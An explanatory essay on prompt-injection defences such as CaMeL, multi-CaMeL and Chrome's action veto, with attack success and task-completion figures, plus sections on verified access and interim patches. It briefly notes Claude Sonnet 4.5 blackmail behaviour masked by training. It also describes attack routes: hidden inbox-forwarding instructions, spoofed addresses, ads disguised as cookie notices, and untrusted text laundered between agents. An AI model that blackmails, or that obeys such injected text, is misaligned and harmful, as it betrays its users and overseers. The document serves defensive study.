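Prompt warnings, filters and refusal training are all meant to stop an agent from following hidden instructions in what it reads. CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind design, limits what those instructions can do if the model follows them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, says agents are vulnerable because trusted requests and untrusted text are mixed in one stream of tokens, a fault that Dingler considers structural. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models.

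Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A privileged model, which sees the request but not the e-mail, writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin.
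3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the e-mail and returns an address. The software labels the address as untrusted because it came from the e-mail.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks a written policy, such as one that allows messages only to known addresses. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user.

If the e-mail contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step for forwarding. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return a false address. The policy in the last step is meant to guard against this, a check that Willison's original design lacked.

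*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee in two parts. Only the user's request and other trusted information can determine the program, so outside text may influence which of its existing branches runs but can't add a new one. The software also enforces the policies on every action. Neither part depends on a model recognising an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't help. Willison contrasts this with a detector that catches 99% of attacks, where an attacker only has to find one of the 1% it misses.

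The guarantee has gaps, and a poisoned web page can still produce a misleading summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proved by computer that one CaMeL-style plan was safe whatever the quarantined model did, but it also showed that labels on data are not enough for every plan. For example, if a plan sends one of two fixed messages depending on a private note, the choice of message reveals something about the note, even though neither message contains any of it.

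The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent its own CaMeL protection, but one agent could include untrusted text in its request to another, which then treated the whole request as trusted. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and enforces the separation in software. They tested all three arrangements on 949 attacks per model.

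| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, partly because the privileged model has to write code for data it has never seen. On a separate set of professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

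With CaMeL, then, GPT-5.5 would complete fewer tasks and do no better in the attack test. That would be a poor reason to reject CaMeL, because the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model. But it would be hard to persuade a company to accept fewer completed tasks in exchange for protection against attacks that haven't appeared in its own tests.

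Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and users who must approve too many actions may start approving everything. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simpler defences.

### What has followed CaMeL

One extension, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), checks the program before it runs. It translates the program into a formal model and checks it against rules that cover the whole task, such as never disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If the program breaks a rule, the privileged model is shown how and can rewrite the program before any action takes place.

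Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, since they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model had to plan for everything that might appear, including cookie notices and failed clicks. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for the office tasks that CaMeL was built for. The best version kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and steer the agent down a branch that was already in the plan. Policies offer little help here, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

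Google has used part of the idea in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model that can veto each action the browsing agent proposes. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. But the planning model still reads the page, so Chrome doesn't have CaMeL's full guarantee. Google therefore adds a classifier for hidden instructions, limits on which sites the agent can use, and user confirmation before purchases. With the full design, the agent would complete fewer tasks, probably too few for a general-purpose browser at present.

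### Finding out who is asking

Some failures happen because neither a model nor a classifier can determine from the text alone whether a claim of permission is true, as in the Talos logs. Verified access supplies that information from outside the conversation. Suppose 10,000 people send the same request and 100 of them mean harm. Without verification, the developer can serve everyone or no one. If a check of identity and employment passes 80% of the legitimate users and 2% of the malicious ones, the developer can help 7,920 legitimate users and 2 malicious ones. The malicious share of those helped falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,000, but the other 1,980 legitimate users are still wrongly refused.

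Anthropic applied this idea in 2026 when it reserved Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, for vetted organisations. It also planned verified access for professionals whose biology questions the rebuilt classifier still sends to a weaker model. Verification makes sense for them because a classifier with a better description of harmless biology can tell homework from weapons work but can't distinguish between two virologists who ask the same question with different intentions.

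To judge such a programme, a developer would need to know how many legitimate specialists are still refused and how often verified accounts are misused. Anthropic's published figures on false refusals measure neither. Verification is also difficult, and in June Anthropic had no reliable way to check even users' nationality. Students, independent researchers and small laboratories may have no employer who can vouch for them, and a criminal can steal a verified account.

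Access control removes the cause of a specialist's false refusal but leaves the dangerous ability in the model. Combining it with filtered training data could work better. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and let it consult a restricted database only when working for a trusted user. A weakness of filtering is that the model can still use dangerous information it reads, but here that would let it help trusted users. If anyone else jailbroke the model, it would still lack the knowledge to answer.

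### When to patch first

All of these fixes have limits that can make a patch the better choice for a while. The cause may take months to find. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update within days because the update was so recent, but the creature words had spread through several releases before OpenAI found their cause. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a model that people are already using. Fixes can also cause new failures, such as the fall in instruction-following and CaMeL's unfinished tasks.

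An interim patch is the right choice when people are being harmed now and the fix will take longer than the patch. The case for patching is stronger when the fix is slower. A prompt line that halves the harm prevents half a day's worth if the fix is a one-day rollback, and a month and a half's worth if the fix is three months of retraining. But a longer wait also gives the team more time to forget that the patch was supposed to be temporary, so someone should own the fix, and the patch should have a written reason and a review date.

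The patch shouldn't hide the failure from the people looking for its cause, which is what Anthropic's training against blackmail did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer can avoid this by repeating the removal test while working on the fix, and can drop the patch once the behaviour no longer returns without it.

For some failures nobody knows which cause to remove, so the developer cannot tell when a patch will stop being needed. The developer can still limit the damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. It recommends narrower agents, designed so that the untrusted text they read cannot trigger any consequential action. The company whose chatbot summarises web pages could follow this advice by not connecting the chatbot to its payment system.
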